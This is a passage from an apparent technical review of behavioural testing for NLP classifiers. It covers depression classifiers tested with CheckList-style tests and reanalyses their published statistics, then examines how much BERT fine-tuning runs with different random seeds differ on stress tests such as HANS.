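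The health tweets are probably an easy task, because a classifier can do well using only the name of the disease a tweet mentions. The interviews were hard. BERT and ALBERT did no better than chance on them and were dropped, leaving only RoBERTa for that task and seven classifiers overall instead of nine. RoBERTa's accuracy was 68.4%, but labelling every utterance "non-depressed" would have given 70.2%. Its published scores imply that it correctly identified only about 8% of the depressed utterances.

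The review *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* mentions an earlier model with an F1 score of 0.84 on these interviews, so they do contain usable evidence of depression. Splitting them into utterances probably caused much of the poor performance, since a one-word answer contains little evidence of the speaker's mental health.

### The 23 tests

The tests are edited versions of each dataset's own test items, and they follow the three types that Ribeiro and colleagues defined for CheckList.

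Two invariance tests (INV) change "he" to "she" or "she" to "he". The model fails a case if its label changes.

Four minimum functionality tests (MFTs) deal with first-person pronouns. Psychologists have found that depressed people use these pronouns more often. Three of the tests replace "I", "me" and "my" in non-depressed texts with the matching forms of "they", "he" or "she". The model passes if it still classifies the text as non-depressed. The fourth changes third-person pronouns in depressed texts to first-person ones, and the model passes if it classifies the text as depressed.

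Seventeen directional tests (DIR) append a sentence about a symptom from the PHQ-9, which adds thoughts of suicide or self-harm to the eight symptoms in the PHQ-8. After a sentence that reports a symptom, such as "I feel tired all the time", the model fails if its confidence in "depressed" drops by more than 0.1. After a sentence that indicates the symptom is absent, such as "I feel rested and full of energy", it fails if that confidence rises by more than 0.1. Some tests use one fixed sentence and others draw on up to five.

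Novikova and Shkaruta ran their candidate symptom sentences through the three kinds of classifier they were testing and kept those that a majority labelled "depressed", with median confidence above 0.5. This removed one of 18 planned tests. The filter guards against badly chosen sentences, but it also discards descriptions of symptoms that the models don't recognise, so the tests miss the failures a tester would most like to find.

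The table shows each classifier's accuracy and its average pass rate on each type of test, in per cent. The averages are calculated from the per-test results in the appendix.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | INV | MFT | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Health tweets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa | Health tweets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| BERT | Health tweets | 96.5 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 71.5 |
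| RoBERTa | Self-diagnosis tweets | 76.9 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| BERT | Self-diagnosis tweets | 75.5 | 98.1 | 75.3 | 61.8 |
| ALBERT | Self-diagnosis tweets | 71.5 | 97.2 | 66.3 | 64.2 |
| RoBERTa | Interviews | 68.4 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 79.8 |

The near-maximum INV scores are only weak evidence that the models treat men and women alike. The pass rates appear to count every text in the test set, and a tweet without "he" or "she" passes automatically. Novikova and Shkaruta caution that passing these tests doesn't rule out gender bias.

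### Why MFT scores follow accuracy

An MFT case in DECK is a test item with a few pronouns changed, and the correct answer is still the item's original label. If these changes don't affect the model's predictions, its pass rate equals its accuracy on test items with that label.

The published accuracy, F1 score and class sizes are enough to work out each model's accuracy on each class. ALBERT, trained on the self-diagnosis tweets, correctly classified 60.19% of the non-depressed tweets and 81.58% of the depressed ones. Its pass rate was also 60.19% when "they" replaced "I" in the non-depressed tweets, and 81.58% when "I" replaced other pronouns in the depressed ones, so these two edits had no net effect. On the other two pronoun tests, its pass rate was less than two points above its accuracy on the unedited tweets.

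RoBERTa's accuracy on the same dataset was 66.8% for non-depressed tweets and 86.0% for depressed ones. It passed 69.1% to 70.2% of cases on the first three tests and 86.0% on the fourth. Removing the first-person pronouns therefore improved its results slightly, by about 3 points at most.

Novikova and Shkaruta interpret the correlation between accuracy and MFT scores as a sign that the models rely on first-person pronouns. The class accuracies are evidence against this, because a model that relied heavily on "I" and "me" should have answered "non-depressed" much more often once those words were removed. The correlation is high because the tests repeat most of the accuracy measurement, and it would have been high for edits to almost any unimportant word.

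### Why DIR scores can ignore accuracy

The directional tests compare the model's confidence before and after the edit, without using the item's label. A model with constant output therefore passes all 17, as it would in CheckList. An accurate model can fail a case because its confidence in "depressed" falls from 0.97 to 0.85.

The near-chance RoBERTa model trained on interviews has the highest DIR average in the table. It passed more than 99.9% of the cases on five of the eight tests with an absence sentence. The model labelled only about 7% of the original utterances "depressed", so these scores may show little except that its confidence in that label rarely rose.

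The results also differ by type of test. BERT, trained on the self-diagnosis tweets, passed an average of 75.6% of the cases that add a symptom but only 46.3% of those that indicate its absence. (Novikova and Shkaruta describe BERT as better on the absence tests, but their appendix shows the reverse.) A model that became more confident in "depressed" after almost any added sentence would produce this pattern. The average over all 17 tests therefore combines a strength and a weakness that may have the same cause.

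In a check on whether length mattered, the texts that failed and those that passed did not differ significantly in length. But every text in that comparison had an extra sentence, so the check can't separate the effect of the symptom from the effect of adding a sentence. Appending a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the weather, would have been a better control.

The scores on the health tweets are stranger. Eight directional tests each append one fixed sentence. RoBERTa passed exactly 41 of the 57 cases on each test, although two of the sentences report a symptom and six indicate its absence. If the scores reflect the sentences' meaning, each symptom sentence must have lowered the model's confidence on 16 tweets, and each of the other six must have raised it on 16. BERT passed 64.9% of cases on each of the five tests that draw on three or five sentences, which concerned hopelessness,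 appetite, failure, concentration and suicide.

One possible explanation is that the software compared each original tweet with the edited version of a different tweet. A confident model that ignored the edits would then show as many rises as falls, and would pass roughly three-quarters of the cases in either direction. The published table can't confirm this conjecture, but the possibility makes the health-tweet scores poor evidence about how the models respond to symptoms.

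### Recalculating the correlations

The first row of the next table gives the published correlations, and the rows below it are new calculations from the paper's appendix. Each classifier is one data point, and its pass rate is the unweighted average over the tests of a given type.

| Calculation | MFT | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| All seven classifiers | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 95% Fisher interval | −0.05 to 0.96 | −0.75 to 0.76 |
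| Without RoBERTa trained on interviews | 0.995 | 0.65 |

With seven classifiers, the near-zero DIR correlation is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Removing the near-chance model changes both correlations and raises the DIR one to 0.65. That estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.96 for the remaining six classifiers.

Two table entries for the interview-trained RoBERTa look wrong. The first is its score of 0.97% on the test that appends "People say I keep a good pace". It scored above 99.9% on five other absence tests, so the figure may be a failure rate or a misprint for 99.97%. The recalculated DIR correlation matches the published 1.6% only with 0.97%, so the published analysis used that value. If 0.97% is a failure rate, the score is 99.03% and the correlation becomes −0.13. RoBERTa's average on tests of physical symptoms also rises from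 72.2% to 76.9%, which overturns the finding that it did best on tests of cognitive symptoms.

The second is the score for changing third-person pronouns to first-person ones in depressed utterances, which is 91.96% in the main table and 100% in the appendix. Neither is plausible for a model that recognised only 8% of the unedited utterances, unless changing the pronouns changed nearly all its answers. If 91.96% is the failure rate, the pass rate is 8.04%, almost the same as the model's accuracy on that class. The MFT correlation over all seven classifiers then becomes 0.99, as expected from tests that measure almost the same thing as accuracy.

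The discrepancy also affects statistical significance. Novikova and Shkaruta report p < 0.05 for the MFT correlation, but a two-sided test with r = 0.723 and seven points gives p = 0.066. Significance at the 0.05 level would require a correlation of about 0.754. Using 91.96% as the pass rate raises the correlation to 0.76, above that threshold, and a one-sided test would also make the published value significant. The significance is fragile because it depends on these choices, although the MFT correlation is probably real but not very informative.

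### Architecture or dataset?

Even a corrected correlation wouldn't show whether accuracy helps in choosing between BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The three classifiers trained on health tweets have accuracies of 96% or more, and the other four are below 77%. Most of the spread in accuracy therefore comes from the datasets, and a correlation across all seven classifiers doesn't separate this effect from any difference between architectures.

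Average pass rates on the INV tests differ by less than three points, yet they correlate with accuracy at 0.80, more strongly than those on the MFTs, mainly because all three health-tweet classifiers scored 100%. The DIR correlation of 0.65 without the interview model also reflects a gap between the two groups, as the health-tweet classifiers averaged 70.7% on those tests and the self-diagnosis classifiers 65.9%.

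The tests also differed across the seven classifiers, because each classifier was tested on edited versions of its own dataset's test items. A higher pass rate on the health tweets could therefore mean that the classifier is better or that the tweets are easier. The health tweet test set is also so small that one tweet changes the score by 1.75 points. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of such tweets would still have about a one in twenty chance of scoring 100%.

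Comparing architectures within one dataset avoids the confounding but leaves only three data points. NoOverfitting Lab makes this comparison for the self-diagnosis tweets in an earlier account of the project. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy, followed by BERT and then ALBERT, and they ranked the same way on the MFT and INV tests. On the directional tests that add a symptom, BERT came first, RoBERTa second and ALBERT last, as they did on the less distant out-of-distribution data. NoOverfitting Lab describes these results as preliminary.

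The second pattern also holds in the 2022 paper. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT averaged 75.6%, 71.1% and 62.0% on the tests that add a symptom, and their F1 scores on both other datasets follow the same order, though BERT leads RoBERTa by only 0.16 points on the health tweets. Accuracy no longer matches the MFT ranking, because BERT now has the highest MFT average.

Training noise could easily account for such differences. Over six random seeds on the self-diagnosis tweets, BERT's accuracy averaged 57.7% (standard deviation 13.7 points) and ALBERT's averaged 68.8% (standard deviation 10.5 points). The comparison used only the best run of each of the three architectures, and their accuracies were within 5.5 points of each other. Three runs selected this way can't establish which architecture is more accurate, or whether the more accurate one does better on behavioural tests.

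### Suicidal ideation

Novikova and Shkaruta found that all three architectures had their lowest average pass rates on the tests of suicidal ideation, at 56.5% for BERT, 65.9% for ALBERT and 70.5% for RoBERTa. This would be a serious weakness in a screening tool, and it would not be visible in overall accuracy. But only two of the 17 directional tests concern suicide, and their results vary widely with the training data.

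BERT had the worst result after training on the self-diagnosis tweets. It passed only 37.2% of cases when the added sentence expressed a wish to die, so its confidence in "depressed" fell by more than 0.1 on most tweets. It passed between 65.9% and 88.4% on the other tests that add a symptom. The three classifiers trained on health tweets passed 77% to 79% of cases on the same suicide test, which was among their best scores. They passed only 60% to 65% when the sentence denied suicidal thoughts or said the writer's family was happy that the writer was alive, but their scores were about as low on the other tests with three or five possible sentences.

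The BERT result justifies a closer look at that model, but it isn't enough to conclude that BERT-family models in general are worse at recognising suicidal ideation than other symptoms.

### Adding the failed tests to the training data

Novikova and Shkaruta then tried to use the tests to improve the models. For each model, they appended sentences from the directional tests with below-average pass rates to texts in the training and development sets. This lengthened the texts without adding new ones. They fine-tuned the models again and measured F1 on the other datasets.

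F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of depressed texts the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of depressed texts it misses. It doesn't count correct "non-depressed" answers, so a model can score fairly well by answering "depressed" every time. The last column shows the F1 such a model would get, calculated from the class sizes. All figures are in per cent.

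| Training data → test data | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | Always "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health → self-diagnosis | 52.6 → 68.1 | 18.8 → 51.8 | 44.5 → 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Health → interviews | 33.8 → 41.5 | 14.2 → 41.1 | 24.0 → 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Interviews → self-diagnosis | – | – | 11.8 → 65.7 | 69.0 |
| Interviews → health | – | – | 65.1 → 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Self-diagnosis → interviews | 36.6 → 42.7 | 39.3 → 41.4 | 37.5 → 38.8 | 45.9 |
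| Self-diagnosis → health | 69.0 → 70.2 | 70.9 → 72.7 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 67.4 |

F1 rose in all 14 comparisons, by up to 53.9 points, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that the tests identify weaknesses that keep the models from generalising.

The last column suggests a less encouraging explanation, that training on the added sentences may mainly have made the models more likely to answer "depressed". After the extra training, only four of the 14 scores beat the strategy of always giving that answer, and all four are on the 57 health tweets. The RoBERTa model trained on health tweets matches that strategy to two decimal places on both of its test sets, at 68.96% and 45.89%, so it almost certainly labelled every text "depressed". The score that rose the most, from 11.8% to 65.7%, is also lower than always answering "depressed" would have achieved.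 Accuracy on each class would have shown whether the models had learned anything else.

Some of the baselines are uncertain too. In the paper's main results, BERT has an F1 of 36.6% when trained on health tweets and tested on interviews, but the training experiment starts from 14.2%. The gain is 26.9 points from the lower baseline and 4.6 from the higher one. The baselines for ALBERT and RoBERTa also differ between the two tables.

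### More recent depression classifiers

Later work suggests how high a correlation to expect from small clinical datasets. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) compared 96 classifiers on an extended version of the DAIC interviews. It correlated the classifiers' cross-validation scores with their scores on the official test set of 56 people. Pearson's r was 0.64 and Kendall's τ was 0.49, although both scores measured ordinary performance on the same collection of interviews. The best classifier in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test. DECK's MFT correlation of 0.72 is higher than the agreement between these two conventional scores, which is further reason to suspect that the MFTs and accuracy measure mostly the same thing.

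Ishikawa and Duke also ran something close to a directional test on real speech. A language model picked out passages in which a person talked a lot about symptoms of depression and passages in which the same person hardly mentioned them. A text classifier's depression score was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, and the difference was positive for all five random seeds. An audio classifier's score was nearly the same on both kinds of passage. This text classifier, at least, responds strongly to whole passages about symptoms, so DECK's results with single appended sentences may understate that sensitivity. The classifier may also depend too much on such talk, since clinical interviewers ask about symptoms directly.

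Recognising a particular symptom is harder. *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small generative model, on finding sentences that are evidence of specific symptoms. The best of four methods averaged an F1 of 0.302 across symptoms, with 0.469 for sadness and zero for loss of energy, which shares vocabulary with tiredness. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) similarly found that large language models without task-specific training did well at separating depressed from non-depressed posts but poorly at grading severity. Most studies would not reveal such a gap between coarse and fine distinctions, since only nine of the 201 that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed predicted individual symptoms, emotions or behaviours.

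Depression classifiers also still transfer poorly between datasets. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a Chinese text classifier with an F1 of about 0.95 on its own dataset. On another set of Chinese interviews, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.27.

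## Equal accuracy, different behaviour across fine-tuning runs

The seven depression classifiers differed in architecture, training data and test items. Fine-tuning one model many times on the same data removes those differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes over the training data. Only the random seed varied, which changed the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

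### A hundred runs of BERT

MNLI's test labels aren't public, so McCoy and colleagues measured in-distribution accuracy on the 9,815 pairs of its development set, which they kept out of training. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 arguably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or world knowledge, such as the length of a forearm.

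On HANS, the runs were consistently alike only when the correct answer was "entailment". Accuracies are in per cent, and guessing would give 50.

| HANS category | Correct answer | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
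| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The widest spread is on pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. These pairs come in five constructions:

| Construction | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist." "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0 | 66 | 19 |
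| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." "The doctors saw the manager." | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." "The banker called the tourists." | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." "The senators helped the managers." | 0 | 4 | 1 |

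The 0% that BERT scored on subject-object swaps in the original HANS study is therefore at the bottom of a wide range, and another seed could have produced a much higher score for the same model. The seed hardly mattered for passives, because every run failed. A category's average can also vary much less between runs than the scores within it. Accuracy on constituent pairs varied by only 21 points overall, but accuracy on those with a clause under a word like "unless" ranged from 14% to 70%.

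McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many sets of weights that fit MNLI about equally well. The random seed determines which of these sets training reaches. To reduce the variation, they suggest building stronger linguistic biases into models and training on data that covers more constructions.

### Ranking runs that are 1.2 points apart

The most accurate run labelled about 118 more MNLI development pairs correctly than the least accurate one. Scores on the lexical overlap cases in HANS span 50 points, which is more than 40 points for every point of MNLI accuracy. Accuracy could rank the runs well on HANS only if very small gains on MNLI reliably accompanied very large gains on HANS. With accuracies this close together, range restriction alone makes a strong correlation unlikely.

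Noise also makes the accuracy differences between runs hard to interpret. Two runs give different labels to 6.9% of the development pairs, so the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is at most √(0.069/9,815), or 0.27 percentage points. Two runs therefore need to be about half a point apart before the difference means much, and most are closer than that. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) later analysed the same 100 models, and its figures imply that the standard deviation of their accuracies is only about 0.26 points. The choice of development pairs could account for up to about half of the variance in accuracy.

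Accuracy wasn't completely uninformative, though. Juneja and colleagues found that it correlated positively with scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. They also found a reason. For each pair of models, they moved in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measured the MNLI loss (the error that training minimises) along the way. Between some models the loss stayed low, and between others it rose to a barrier. This sorted the runs into two clusters:

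| Cluster | Runs | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4 | 30.1 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9 | 9.6 |

The gap between the clusters would produce a correlation of roughly 0.3 even if accuracy were unrelated to HANS performance within either cluster. The positive correlation may therefore arise mostly because the 12 runs in the smaller cluster were slightly worse at MNLI and much worse at lexical overlap.

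On the constituent pairs, the more accurate runs instead tended to do worse. Juneja and colleagues think that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. Such a model relies on lexical overlap, but it can't use a heuristic based on grammatical units it doesn't detect. If they are right, choosing the most accurate of the 100 runs would on average reduce one HANS weakness and increase another.

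Longer training doesn't seem to merge the clusters. Juneja and colleagues followed a similar set of runs on the Quora duplicate-question task. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the better cluster, while those well inside either cluster moved deeper into it.

### Ten runs of ALBERT

In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) ran a smaller experiment on sentiment. They fine-tuned ALBERT-large on SST-2 with ten seeds and ran each model on 18 CheckList tests adapted to film reviews.

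One of the ten runs scored 90.8% on the 872 validation sentences, while the other nine scored between 94.2% and 95.1%. Khurana and colleagues had begun with five seeds and added five more, which confirmed that this run was an outlier. It also had a high error rate on CheckList, so its low accuracy was a useful warning sign here. Such warnings matter more on some datasets than on others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.07 points on the Quora questions but 12.8 on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects. When accuracy varies as much as it did on COPA, checking it is a sensible way to discard failed runs.

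Khurana and colleagues excluded the outlier from their main analysis. The most accurate of the nine remaining runs classified only eight more validation sentences correctly than the least accurate. All nine made no mistakes on four of the easiest tests, such as single positive words, and had similar error rates on most of the others. Error rates varied most on negated positive statements with neutral words in the middle. The same three runs had the lowest error rates on this test and on simpler negations. They ranked joint first, third and joint fifth in accuracy. Selecting a run by accuracy would have left two tied for first, only one of which was among the three best at negation.

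Runs with similar error rates also made different errors. For each pair of runs, Khurana and colleagues divided the number of cases that both failed by the number that at least one failed. This overlap was low on most tests. They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.39 for errors on the validation set, but 0.11 for negations with neutral words in the middle and 0.03 for simpler negations. The highest value on any CheckList test was 0.58, for opinions that depend on the genre, where all nine runs misread "terrifying" as criticism of a horror film, for example. Two runs with the same pass rate on negation may therefore fail on largely different sentences, a difference that a correlation between accuracy and pass rate doesn't measure.

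The study's main aim was to test whether stochastic weight averaging would make the runs more alike. This technique trains a model normally for a while (here two passes over the data), then continues at a constant learning rate and averages the weights saved after each further pass. It is a substitute for training several models and combining them, and it needs less compute.

Averaging raised validation accuracy for seven of the ten seeds, with at most four more sentences classified correctly, and slightly reduced most CheckList error rates. Most runs improved on the negations with neutral words in the middle, some of them by a lot, but two became much worse, including one whose validation accuracy had risen by the full four sentences.

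Averaging weights lowered the error rates of most runs but did not remove their individual weaknesses, as the runs hardly became more consistent in which cases they failed. With all nine normal seeds, kappa on the validation errors rose only from 0.39 to 0.41, and on the CheckList tests it mostly stayed about the same. The first four seeds alone had shown a larger rise on the validation errors, from 0.23 to 0.36.

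### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline consists of a type of model, a training set and a procedure for choosing one predictor from those the model can represent. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with close to the lowest error on data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when those predictors behave differently on other data, because held-out accuracy can't be used to pick out one that behaves well.

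D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of a model needing a shortcut to reach the highest accuracy. Their example of the familiar problem is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement that the image might not otherwise contain, so any predictor with the best possible held-out accuracy would have had to use them. Identically trained models should therefore share the defect. With underspecification, equally accurate models without the defect exist, and whether training produces one depends partly on chance.

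Repeating the training with different seeds can help to show whether a behaviour is underspecified. It is underspecified if changing the seed leaves accuracy almost the same but greatly changes the score on a test of that behaviour. BERT's results on subject-object swaps clearly meet this criterion. Its results on passives don't, since all 100 runs failed, and a different seed is unlikely to solve that problem.

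### Gendered shortcuts and other stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each task, producing 100 models per task. They then tested the models with "stress tests", inputs designed to expose particular weaknesses.

Two of the tasks concerned gender. In the first, a model scores how similar two sentences are. The stress test compares "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and takes the difference between the two similarity scores. It repeats this for many professions and correlates the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A correlation near zero means the model doesn't use gender as a shortcut. In the second task, a model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The stress test measures how much the pronoun's gender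 changes the model's confidence that the pronoun refers to the person with a given profession.

On the similarity task, all 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the pronoun task, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between task performance and gender correlation was 0.21 for similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. Both values are small and positive, which means that models that performed better relied slightly more on gender. A model can evidently do well on these tasks without relying strongly on gender.

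For NLI, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on a suite of altered or specially built examples by Naik and colleagues. Accuracy on the "matched" MNLI test data, which has the same genres as the training set, ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. The table gives the rank correlation between this accuracy and other scores. The last column, newly calculated from the published F statistics, estimates the share of each score's variance that comes from the pre-training seed. Most of the rest comes from fine-tuning.

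| Score | ρ with matched MNLI accuracy | 95% interval | Share from pre-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, other genres | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 | 49% |
| HANS | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 16% |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 | 55% |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.38 | 36% |
| Negation | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 | 48% |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.28 | 31% |
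| Antonyms | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 42% |

D'Amour and colleagues rightly conclude that choosing a model by test accuracy wouldn't generally find the one that does best on the stress tests. But the first row is a baseline for the others, because MNLI's "mismatched" test set is an ordinary one that differs from the matched set only in genre. Matched accuracy predicted mismatched accuracy hardly any better than it predicted performance on HANS. Over these 100 runs, matched accuracy varied so little that it predicted almost nothing, so the near-zero correlation for HANS isn't evidence that HANS measures something unusually distinct from accuracy.

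The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they seem to treat the 100 models as independent although only five pre-trained copies underlie them.

### The pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed

McCoy and colleagues suspected that runs would differ even more if BERT's pre-training were also repeated, and the last column of the table supports this. By the same calculation, the pre-training seed accounts for about 3% of the variance in matched MNLI accuracy, but between 16% and 55% of the variance in the other scores. For the gender correlations, it accounts for about 30% on similarity and 26% on pronouns. Estimates from five pre-trained copies are rough, but the effect very likely exists. On HANS, at least, the fine-tuning seed seems to matter more than the pre-training seed.

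*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides a larger sample, with 25 pre-trained copies of BERT-base, each fine-tuned five times. Two models fine-tuned from the same copy gave the same answer on 93.6% of MNLI examples, compared with 90.1% for two models from different copies. On the HANS pairs whose correct answer is "non-entailment", these figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed.

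The pre-training seed had a bigger influence in Sellam and colleagues' own study of gender and pronouns. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. When the correlation was averaged over five runs for each pre-trained copy, its standard deviation between copies was 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the copies were interchangeable. They conclude that differences in pre-training explain most of the variance. This may be partly because they froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, which limited how much the second stage of training could change the model's behaviour.

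The pre-training seed mattered even more in a recent experiment. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differ only in their pre-training seeds. Their final pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, but their scores on data that required generalising beyond the fine-tuning distribution varied 7.2-fold. Models that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task in-distribution as well as those that did. When seven of the models were each fine-tuned with 14 seeds, the fine-tuning seed made a substantial difference only to borderline cases, and the other models generalised consistently well or consistently badly.

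A developer who fine-tunes a public model repeatedly and tests every copy can find a better run, as the range on subject-object swaps suggests. But these results imply that the gain is limited, because all the copies share the chance effects of a single pre-training run.

### Has the spread shrunk?

For BERT-base, test-set accuracy has not predicted behavioural test scores. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI as a baseline. Accuracy was 84.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but the mean score on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS was 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Training the model to avoid the shortcuts that the method found raised the mean to 54.3%, but the three seeds scored 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7%. The spread is wider partly because scores near zero have little room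 to vary. Even so, a developer who trained only once could have judged the method very good or rather poor.

Better pre-training seems to help more. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which did significantly better than BERT on the lexical overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. They also trained BERT's classification head alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This largely removed the clusters, since the runs began from similar heads, but HANS scores changed only slightly. Clusters may therefore explain the worst runs better than they explain the general spread.

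Larger models may vary less between runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pre-trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged sharply partway through training and later grew more alike again only in the larger models. However, similar next-word predictions don't guarantee similar behaviour after fine-tuning.

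Direct evidence from generative models is mixed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematical reasoning with three seeds. After 80 training steps, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.5 points on each of eight general benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much larger differences among three runs of one recipe for a model that reasons in Greek. One run averaged 76.2 overall and 56.2 on logic, while another averaged 68.7 and 35.6. The weaker run left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% for the stronger one, so its logic score may partly reflect a formatting problem. In this case, the more accurate run also followed the required format more often, so the average score would have identified the better run.

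Safety can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on the same data. The harmfulness score varied most for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

None of these three studies uses both many seeds and a test as specific as HANS. The small spread for Qwen3-14B-Base was measured on broad benchmarks, and BERT's MNLI accuracy varied just as little across runs while its scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

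## Correlation over the course of training, and why template tests swing

McCoy and colleagues compared their 100 BERT runs at the end of training, when all had nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy varies far more within a training run, because it starts low and rises as the model learns the task. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used this wider range to check whether checkpoints with higher accuracy also do better on behavioural tests.

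### Eight models and fifteen test sets

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned eight NLI models with ten random seeds each. Six were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another pre-trained model of the same period). The other two were versions of ESIM, a network that predates BERT, with and without pre-trained word representations. The training data combined MNLI with SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, which gave 117 per run.

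Three of the test sets are standard held-out data, from SNLI and the two halves of MNLI. The other twelve are "analysis sets", built to probe particular abilities or weaknesses. They include HANS and the six stress tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), which cover word overlap, negation, antonyms, numbers, length and spelling. The rest include a harder subset of SNLI and two sets on quantities from the EQUATE suite, one of natural text and one synthetic. The numerical stress test makes up 91% of the synthetic set by size, so similar results on the two are not independent evidence.

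### Correlation across checkpoints

The rank correlation across checkpoints, averaged over the seeds, was above 0.95 between any two of the three standard sets. Most correlations with the analysis sets were much lower, especially between MNLI or SNLI and the word-overlap and numerical stress tests.

The correlations among the standard sets are a useful baseline. The two halves of MNLI barely correlated over D'Amour and colleagues' 100 finished models, but they correlate almost perfectly over checkpoints, so a narrow range of accuracies can't explain the weak correlations with the analysis sets. The figure of 0.95 is somewhat inflated, though, because any two scores that rise steadily during training will correlate highly, even if they measure unrelated abilities. The weak correlations mainly show that scores on some analysis sets don't rise steadily. In one BERT run, the numerical score changed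 sharply between neighbouring checkpoints while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve.

HANS scores can also keep improving after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that better results on HANS require longer fine-tuning, which barely affects the MNLI accuracy of larger models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that BERT-base does significantly better on HANS after more than ten passes over the training data than after the usual three. A developer who ends training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore miss later gains on HANS.

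### The size of the swings

Zhou and colleagues also compared how much final scores vary between seeds. Larger test sets should give steadier scores, so they adjusted for size:

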